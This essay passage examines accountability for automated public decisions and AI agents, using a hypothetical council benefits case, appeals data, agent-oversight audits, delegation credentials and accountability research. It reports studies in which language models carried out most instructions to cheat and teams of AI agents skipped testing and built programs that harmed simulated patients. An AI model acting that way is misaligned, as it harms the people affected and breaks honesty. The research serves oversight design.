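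The inspector general of the US health department, whose office produced the nursing facility figures, was still right to be alarmed by them, because a very high reversal rate is a good reason to investigate, even though it can't replace an investigation. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* singled out naviHealth, a contractor that handled half of the requests. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal, and the office questioned whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly.

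To find out how many denials are wrong, somebody has to check a random sample that includes cases nobody appealed. An earlier report from the same office, HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, did this with 250 denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials that year, over six times the error rate in the sample. But people appealed only 7.5% of denials, so even if every reversal corrected one of these mistakes, appeals would have caught only about half of them. The sample covered many kinds of treatment, so the 13% can't settle the question about nursing facilities.

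A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. The doctor may have left out a document and sent it with the appeal. The insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid an outside review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the insurer's public quality rating. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in private Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither Medicaid nor marketplace plans have the automatic outside review. The inspector general's office has suggested that the automatic review may explain part of the difference, because insurers read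 an appeal more carefully when they know that someone else will read it next.

In the EU, outside bodies also review social media companies' moderation decisions. The companies themselves reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who take a dispute outside the platform are not a random sample of users, so the 52% doesn't show that the platforms' own reviewers are wrong half the time. Demand for outside review seems to be growing, since one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, according to Courthouse News.

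The council could learn more from a small random sample of flags than from all its appeals. Checking 100 of the 1,816 flags, at half an hour each including a call to the claimant, would take Ruiz's team about 50 hours. The team would probably find around 65 wrong flags, even if none of those claimants had complained.

### Correcting cases that nobody raised

When Ruiz accepts that the lodger has moved out, she also learns that other people may have been wrongly flagged. The score relied on a record that nobody had confirmed for two years, and in the earlier example such records caused 400 of the wrong flags. She should get the council to recheck those cases without waiting for each person to call. Robodebt went on for years partly because the department corrected the debts of people who won at the tribunal and left everyone else's alone.

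Britain's current effort to correct Carer's Allowance errors shows what this involves. The allowance is a small weekly benefit for unpaid carers, who lose it if they earn too much. From April 2015 to September 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions' guidance to staff on averaging irregular earnings did not match the law. Tens of thousands of carers received unexpected demands for repayment. An independent review blamed systemic problems, not the carers, according to the Centre for Care's *Accountability and action at last for unpaid carers* (2026). The fault lay in written guidance, not software, but correcting it takes the same steps as correcting an automated system's errors.

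In April 2026 the department began reassessing more than 200,000 cases, and it expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers. The minister said in UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026) that in most cases the department already has the information it needs and the carer doesn't have to do anything. This is much better than waiting for appeals, because a carer could hardly have known that the department's internal guidance misstated the law.

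The department may already have deleted the data on some older cases, because data protection law doesn't allow it to keep personal data longer than necessary. Those carers will have to apply through an online form, so the correction will reach only people who hear about it and come forward. The department also kept pursuing carers for debts while it was reviewing them, according to Benefits and Work's *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review*. If the council takes several months to recheck 400 cases, it should restore the payments before rechecking them, since it already knows the evidence is poor.

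### A record that connects the steps

When the care worker calls, the case number in the letter should lead Ruiz to the household record and its date, the version of the score that used that record, the officer's approval, the letter, and eventually the outcome of the complaint. If each of these is in a different system under a different reference, she could spend a week putting them together, and she couldn't search for other flags with the same cause.

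The council shouldn't keep everything forever, because a complete file on every claimant's household would create a risk of misuse, and the care worker has already suffered from one organisation's old data about her home. It could keep the few items that explain a decision for as long as people typically take to discover a mistake, and delete the rest sooner. If a claimant disputes a decision, the council could keep the file until the dispute ends. The Carer's Allowance guidance was wrong for more than ten years, though, which is longer than any reasonable retention period.

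### Impact assessments as something to contest

All these steps begin after the score has flagged someone. An impact assessment could give people something to dispute before the council starts using the score. Metcalf and colleagues, who take environmental law as their model, note that opponents of a building project can challenge its assessment in three ways. Tenants could challenge the council's assessment in the same ways. They could argue that it left out an important effect, such as evictions of families with children. They could accept its scope but object to its methods, for example if the provider had tested the score only on people with steady jobs. Or they could argue that the council should have chosen a less harmful alternative, such as a better application form.

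The organisation that wants the system usually writes the assessment. Metcalf and colleagues argue that companies have an incentive to stay ignorant of the harm they cause, because a court may hold them liable for dangers they knew about and ignored. A provider that never counts how often its system wrongly flags people with irregular incomes can truthfully report that it knows of no problem. A legal duty to look for particular harms weakens this incentive if somebody enforces the duty.

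New York City's experience with a narrower kind of assessment is discouraging. Since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, calls it the first law of its kind in the world. In December 2025 the state comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's auditors found 17 possible breaches at 32 companies where the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

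Even with full compliance, the audits would miss a lot because they cover only race and gender. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a tutoring company that settled a case in which the federal regulator accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. An audit under the New York law wouldn't have had to examine age. A table of results by race and gender also wouldn't help an applicant whom the software rejected because of an error in her file. Published assessments can help groups challenge a system, but an individual still needs someone like Ruiz.

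### When an agent acts and nobody is watching

AI agents make these steps harder to arrange, because people use agents so that they don't have to watch the work. The less a person supervises an agent, the more she depends on the software around it to limit what it can do, record what it did, stop it in time and help repair the damage. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call this the "reduced-supervision paradox" in *When Agents Act Unwatched*.

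Suppose a woman and her brother share an airline booking. She asks her agent to cancel her trip, and it cancels the whole booking, including her brother's seat. Shi and DiFranzo would follow this action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. She had permission to cancel her own seat but perhaps not his. The agent's log records which button it pressed. A checkpoint just before the cancellation, with both names on the screen, would probably have prevented the mistake, while a message afterwards would only have reported it. A separate check against the airline's passenger list might also have caught it, but asking the same agent whether it was sure might not. If the ticket is nonrefundable, nobody can simply undo the cancellation, and somebody will have to pay for a new ticket. The brother, who never used the agent or saw his sister's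 instructions, may not find out until he gets to the airport.

Shi and DiFranzo looked for such stages in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They counted a feature as clearly visible only if a document gave explicit evidence of it and enough detail to show its purpose.

| Feature | Clearly visible | Partly visible |
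|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation: which tools and systems the agent acts through | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring traces: a record of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| A checkpoint before an important action | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery: a way to undo or repair the effect | 2 | 38 |
| Contestability: a way for someone to challenge the action and get a review | 1 | 28 |

The only clear case of contestability came from work on designing AI that people can challenge, and it did not describe an actual agent. Of the 63 documents, 30 clearly recognised that agents affect third parties, but they rarely explained what someone like the brother could do about it.

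The audit measures what the public can see, so it can't show how often companies have good controls that they don't describe. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail instead of a representative sample, and one person did the main coding without a second coder to compare results. Many of the documents are also research papers, and there is no reason for a paper that introduces a new test for agents to discuss complaints, because it has no customers. The other 17 documents show a similar pattern, with nine clear traces and no clear recovery, but the sample is small.

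A complaints procedure is of no use to the brother if it is hidden from him. When a product is already in use, the lack of a public route for outsiders is therefore fairly good evidence that they don't have one. Lack of public information is weaker evidence about internal features, such as a tool that a company's engineers use to undo an agent's mistakes, because the customer can benefit from the tool without knowing about it.

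Shi and DiFranzo warn that better logs can look like accountability without helping the affected person. They suggest giving each important action a reference number and showing different people different parts of its record. The developer might see every step, while the brother would see only that an agent had cancelled his seat, on whose authority it acted, which company is responsible and how to object. This is much like the council's letter and case number, except that the company has to send it to someone who isn't its customer.

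### What a delegation credential proves

Researchers have done a good deal of technical work on one part of that record, the authority behind an action. A delegation credential is a digitally signed statement that a particular agent may act for a particular person or organisation, within set limits. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which those limits include the permitted actions, a budget and an expiry time.

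Suppose the council gives its agent a credential that lets it check the households of listed claimants and spend up to €500 on records until 30 June. The agent shows the credential to the data supplier's agent, which uses the council's public key to confirm that the council signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The supplier's agent then checks the limits and whether the council has withdrawn the credential. If the council's agent asks about somebody who isn't on the list, or makes a request after 30 June, the supplier can refuse.

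The council gains most from this. It can hand over a task without handing over its whole budget, cancel the authority if something goes wrong, and prove that an agent went beyond its instructions. The supplier gains too, since the council can't later deny that it authorised the request. Ramil and colleagues list such denials among the threats their system should defeat.

The care worker takes no part in the exchange. The agent asked about a claimant on the list, before 30 June and within budget, so the credential was valid when the supplier sent the lodger's record and the council acted on it. The credential proves that the council authorised the check, but not that the record was right or that the council should have relied on it. The care worker doesn't know that the credential exists and can't withdraw it.

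It could still help her indirectly. Ramil and colleagues also want an agent's identity to include a digital fingerprint of its model, which would change if someone replaced the model. A stored fingerprint would show that the provider had replaced the model since it flagged her, but the decision could be rerun only if the provider had kept the old model.

Credentials would be most useful when nobody knows who operates an agent. If the site where Scott Shambaugh reviewed code had required every agent to present one, the operator of MJ Rathbun would have had more trouble staying anonymous. But a credential's signature only proves that the holder of a certain key authorised the agent. Somebody also has to know who holds the key and be willing to contact that person when a stranger complains. A site could do this without publishing the operator's name, by passing on complaints and suspending the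 agent if the operator didn't reply.

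## Whether naming a responsible person improves decisions

Dana Ruiz's name on the letter gives the care worker someone to call. It may also affect how carefully the council decides, though researchers disagree about whether the effect is good or bad.

On one view, people take more care when they know they must answer for the result. An officer who expects to explain each stopped payment will open the file. Researchers who study accidents are more doubtful. The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. An accident happens when the holes line up, and the person at the last slice tends to get the blame. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that looking for someone to blame teaches staff to keep quiet about mistakes, so the organisation never learns about the other holes. In the care worker's case, the other holes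 included the old record, the 3% and the two-minute reviews, and suspending the officer would fix none of them.

The two views are hard to tell apart in an organisation's own figures. If recorded mistakes fell after the council named Ruiz, staff might be making fewer mistakes or reporting fewer of them.

### When having to answer makes people think

Hundreds of experiments have tested the first view. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 of them and finds many good effects on individual decisions, but warns that the results don't always carry over to public bodies. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, draws on an influential 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock and reports more mixed effects. Accountability can make people judge probabilities better and take contrary evidence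 more seriously, but it can also make them defensive, more easily distracted by weak evidence, and more willing to keep spending on a failing project.

Whether naming a responsible person improves decisions depends a lot on the timing and the audience. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock says that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. In the kind that does, people expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and feel no pressure to justify something they have already said or done. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, explain that people who know what the audience wants to hear can simply say it, and people who have already taken a position tend to defend it. People have reason to look for the flaws in their own thinking only when they can do neither.

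This creates a difficulty for relational accountability, because it is obvious what the care worker wants. An officer who answered only to claimants could avoid trouble by approving fewer stops, and one who answered only to the finance team could do so by approving all of them, without thinking any harder about which stops were right. The council still owes the care worker an answer, but if it also wants better decisions, it should add a reviewer who might object to a stop that was wrongly approved or wrongly refused.

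Tetlock and Mellers make a related point about intelligence analysts, that pressure can change which mistakes people make without making them any better at telling cases apart. Suppose the officer became nervous about wrong stops and rejected half of the 1,816 flags at random. Wrong stops would fall from 1,176 to about 588, and she would look much more careful. But the council would be overpaying about 480 people undetected instead of 160, and 65% of its stops would still be wrong.

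The findings on timing support sending the letter a month before the payment stops, since the officer then knows, before she commits herself, that she may face questions. They also support having Ruiz take the care worker's call, because the officer who approved the flag is likely to defend it.

### Judging the result or the reasoning

An organisation can hold people to account for their results, for how they reached them, or for both. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the three approaches in a ten-month forecasting contest with 1,850 people and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and answering "50%" to a yes-or-no question earns 0.5.

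Chang and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to be judged on accuracy, reasoning, or both. The combined forecasts of those judged on accuracy scored 0.28 (lower is better), compared with 0.30 for those judged on both and 0.33 for those judged only on reasoning. In a separate comparison, forecasters who answered to nobody scored 0.41, against 0.28 for those judged on accuracy. That larger difference is less reliable because the two groups weren't well matched and the unaccountable forecasters also got no feedback, which may be why they did worse.

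The council's officer learns that she wrongly stopped a payment only if somebody complains, whereas a forecaster eventually learns whether North Korea tested a missile. Before the council judges her on results, it needs to check a sample of her decisions and tell her what it found.

Judging people on their reasoning had one advantage in the contest, as their written explanations helped other forecasters more. But it can also become a ritual. An officer could fill in every box on a checklist and still approve the care worker's flag. People judged on results can also manipulate them. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company Heinz who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, and secured them by changing shipment dates and paying for services early.

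Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, give two reasons to be careful with the laboratory results. Participants usually don't know what their judges consider good reasoning, whereas employees generally do and can conform to it. The wording of the request may also matter, since "Justify your views" sounds like a prosecution, while "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sounds like curiosity. Patil and colleagues suspect that experimenters have often treated the people they judged on reasoning more respectfully than those they judged on outcomes, which could explain part of the benefit.

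*Do the Right Thing* found, in a simulated meeting with advertising professionals, that accountability could lead people to stress whatever was acceptable to those they answered to instead of the most accurate information. *Dissecting multiple accountabilities* (Aleksovska and Schillemans, 2022) found that conflicting demands had a greater effect than the number of bodies they answered to on whether 270 Dutch regulators procrastinated or sought help, so overload may be partly due to contradictory instructions.

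### Answering for what a machine suggested

The officer also has a machine's recommendation in front of her. In *Automation*, Skitka reports a NASA-funded experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task, and half of them had a computer aid that told them when to act. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid wasn't. Students with the aid still did better overall, handling about 89 of 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it.

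It's less clear that accountability prevents such mistakes. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful pilots. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more mistakes, except when the experimenters held them accountable.

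Students may have had more room to improve than pilots, who already answer for their flying every day. Like the pilots, the council's officer could lose her job, but she has no reliable gauge to look at. Even if accountability made her want to check, she would need time and a phone to do so.

### Vague instructions

Delegation also affects the person who gives the instructions. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people one US cent for each point they reported on ten rolls of a die. Honest reports earned about 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them.

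| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants who cheat by writing rules have to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6", while those who turn a dial towards profit never have to say what the machine should do. Köbis and colleagues think that this makes cheating morally easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. The results were nearly the same in a second experiment, where participants could choose whether to delegate.

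In a further experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for a person and those for a machine. Across this task and a similar one about tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while language models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models were GPT-4 and others of its time, so those percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But an organisation that replaces staff with software can still lose people who might have refused.

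A head of benefits who tells a supplier to "recover as much as possible" is turning the dial, because she sets a goal and leaves the supplier to choose the rule. If the council names her as the person responsible, it should also make her sign the rule itself, for example that support stops when a household record shows a second adult, even if nobody has confirmed the record for two years. She might hesitate to sign that. The experiments don't show that she would, since nobody in them had to answer for their instructions, and somebody signed the council's contract even though it stated the 3% explicitly.

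### Whether blame follows control

If the council doesn't name a responsible person, public blame may not fall on the right one. In an experiment published by Edmond Awad and colleagues in 2020, people judged hypothetical accidents in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less than the human.

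The care worker's case is of the second kind, because both the score and the officer got her wrong. If people reacted as they did to the car accidents, the officer would get more than her share of the blame, which is the pattern Elish found in press coverage of aviation and nuclear accidents. In the bail experiment described earlier, people blamed humans and AI systems about equally, although they thought the humans had more authority and more obligations. Other studies point to technology chiefs, suppliers or boards, according to Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*

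These results don't fit one simple pattern, but they give little reason to expect people to blame whoever had the most control. Participants in Awad's experiment read about two drivers and a mistake. The person with the most control over the council's mistakes set the two-minute review time months before they happened, so she wouldn't appear in a similar account. If the council wants her to answer for those mistakes, it will have to name her in advance.

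### A safety lead among AI agents

People are also less likely to act when others could. In an experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of participants went to help when they thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure. Only 31% did when they believed four others could hear it too, as tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026) recounts. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov, however, use "diffusion" to mean a decision that several people could each have prevented.

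AI agents show a similar pattern. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause and tried to fix it.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore couldn't meet both goals and had to choose between them.

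Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. When all the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With Anthropic's less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. But the gap wasn't always larger for more capable models. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

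Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The researchers also changed how the teams worked, with these average results across the five models.

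| Added to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 | 62% |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Neither did telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety, or requiring them all to report concerns to the manager. The safety lead had a specific job and could change any file, whoever had written it. This fits the earlier argument that Ruiz needs the power to restore payments, and it is a reason to doubt that declaring safety everyone's responsibility helps.

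This evidence is limited even for AI agents. All five models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and in the news task the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of them. Catching more sepsis cases also meant treating more patients, so the lead may have made the team more cautious without making it better at telling who was ill. More caution was still a success by the standard of Srinivasan and colleagues, who wanted teams to choose as a single agent would.

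The figures shouldn't be treated as a forecast for a benefits office. The agents stuck to their assigned parts largely because developers train them to follow instructions, whereas a bystander who hears a seizure may be afraid or embarrassed. More importantly, the lead had no job, reputation or friends to protect. Dekker worries that people hide mistakes when they expect to suffer for them, and the experiment couldn't have detected that. It does show that giving one party a clear job and enough power can help even when nobody can punish it. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to name a responsible person without singling them out for blame, though the experiment doesn't show whether a clear job and enough power are sufficient for people.

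### Three questions after a mistake

Hospitals have tried to combine responsibility with openness under the name "just culture". Ireland's health service, the HSE, describes it as shared accountability in which individuals don't answer for system failings they can't control. In many versions, managers use a flow chart to judge how culpable someone was, which typically leads to warnings or suspensions, according to *Restorative Just Culture*. Someone still has to decide whether a mistake was honest or culpable, and that person usually has more power than the one under investigation.

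According to Patient Safety Learning, people in a restorative just culture start by asking who was hurt, what those people need and who has a duty to provide it. In the council's case, the care worker and the other 1,175 people were hurt. She needs her rent, the reason for the decision and a corrected record. The council is obliged to provide them, and Ruiz can do so on its behalf. The officer may also need something, such as more than two minutes per file.

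Answering the third question still means naming someone who has to act, so the approach keeps named responsibility but changes what people expect of the person they name. Ruiz has to put things right, without anyone having to show that she caused the mistake. This largely reconciles the two views, because the care worker gets an answer and the officer has less reason to hide what happened.

The best-known example is Mersey Care, a mental health trust in England's public health service. According to *The last resort*, it suspended and dismissed fewer staff after adopting the approach, and it also saw more reports of adverse events, less absence and better retention. But the trust's own executives and Dekker helped write the main study of these effects, which is also called *Restorative Just Culture* (2019). One trust's experience can't show what would have happened without the change, and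 the rise in reports could mean that staff became more open or that more went wrong.

*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review published in September 2026, covers 44 studies. None of them followed staff over time to see whether an organisation's response to incidents changed how often they reported mistakes or how willing they were to speak up. It is plausible that less blame produces more reports, but none of these studies tested it directly. Staff interviewed for *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* said that incidents go unreported partly because people don't understand the process, so fear is not the only reason for silence.

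For relational accountability, the more serious gap concerns the patient. Much of this research treats the nurse or doctor as a "second victim" and measures how staff fare afterwards, which is reasonable, but a hospital could do well on those measures while telling the patient nothing. In one Romanian survey the review describes, only 12.5% of nurses said they had ever told a patient about an adverse event. Nurses who rated their hospital's safety culture more highly were more likely to apologise, though a survey taken at one time can't show that the culture caused this. A council that borrowed the approach would have to start with the care worker when asking who was hurt.

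### Answering without punishment

Neither Bovens's definition of accountability nor Kiener's strict answerability requires punishment, so the HSE's principle should apply to blame and discipline but not to explanations. The officer doesn't control how much time she gets for each file, but she is still the person who knows what she did with it.

A promise never to punish anyone would go too far. HCPC's *How Mersey Care focused their workplace culture on justice and learning* says that a culture where "anything goes" would be as inexcusable as a culture of blame. If the officer had invented a phone call to make a stop look justified, the council should discipline her. The officials who misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt hid what they knew, so an amnesty for honest mistakes shouldn't protect them. Senior people would also benefit most from a loose definition of "the system", since they designed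 much of it.

Aviation keeps the two kinds of inquiry separate. Under international rules, accident investigators try to prevent future accidents and leave questions of blame to others. The council could do the same by letting Ruiz collect accounts that managers couldn't use for discipline, unless somebody had lied or acted deliberately. This protection can make punishment harder, as in Australia, where the anti-corruption commission obtained admissions that prosecutors couldn't use. The care worker might learn the full story and then find that nobody would lose their career over it. Some people in her position would consider that a bad trade-off, and they might be right.

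### Paying without finding fault

No-fault compensation separates payment from blame. Since 1974, New Zealand has had a public scheme that pays people injured in accidents, whoever caused them, and in return they mostly can't sue for compensation. Injured people don't have to spend years proving negligence, and a doctor can admit a mistake without facing a claim for damages. But a patient can be paid without learning what went wrong. New Zealand also has a Health and Disability Commissioner, who investigates patients' complaints and can recommend an apology.

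Suppose the council set up a fund that immediately repaid every wrongly stopped claimant and added €100. If the extra money came out of the benefits department's budget, the 1,176 wrong stops would cost it €117,600. Half-hour reviews would take about 850 hours more than two-minute ones, costing €34,000 at €40 an hour. The department would save money by switching to the longer reviews if they prevented more than about 340 wrong stops, or 29% of them. A no-fault payment can therefore encourage care without anyone identifying who was at fault, as long as the people who pay can prevent mistakes.

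But the fund could also become an accountability sink. The department might choose to pay €100 per person instead of correcting its mistakes, and the care worker would get her money while the lodger's record stayed uncorrected. The council could guard against this by paying her immediately but keeping her case open until Ruiz had found out why the payment stopped, told her, and had the record corrected.
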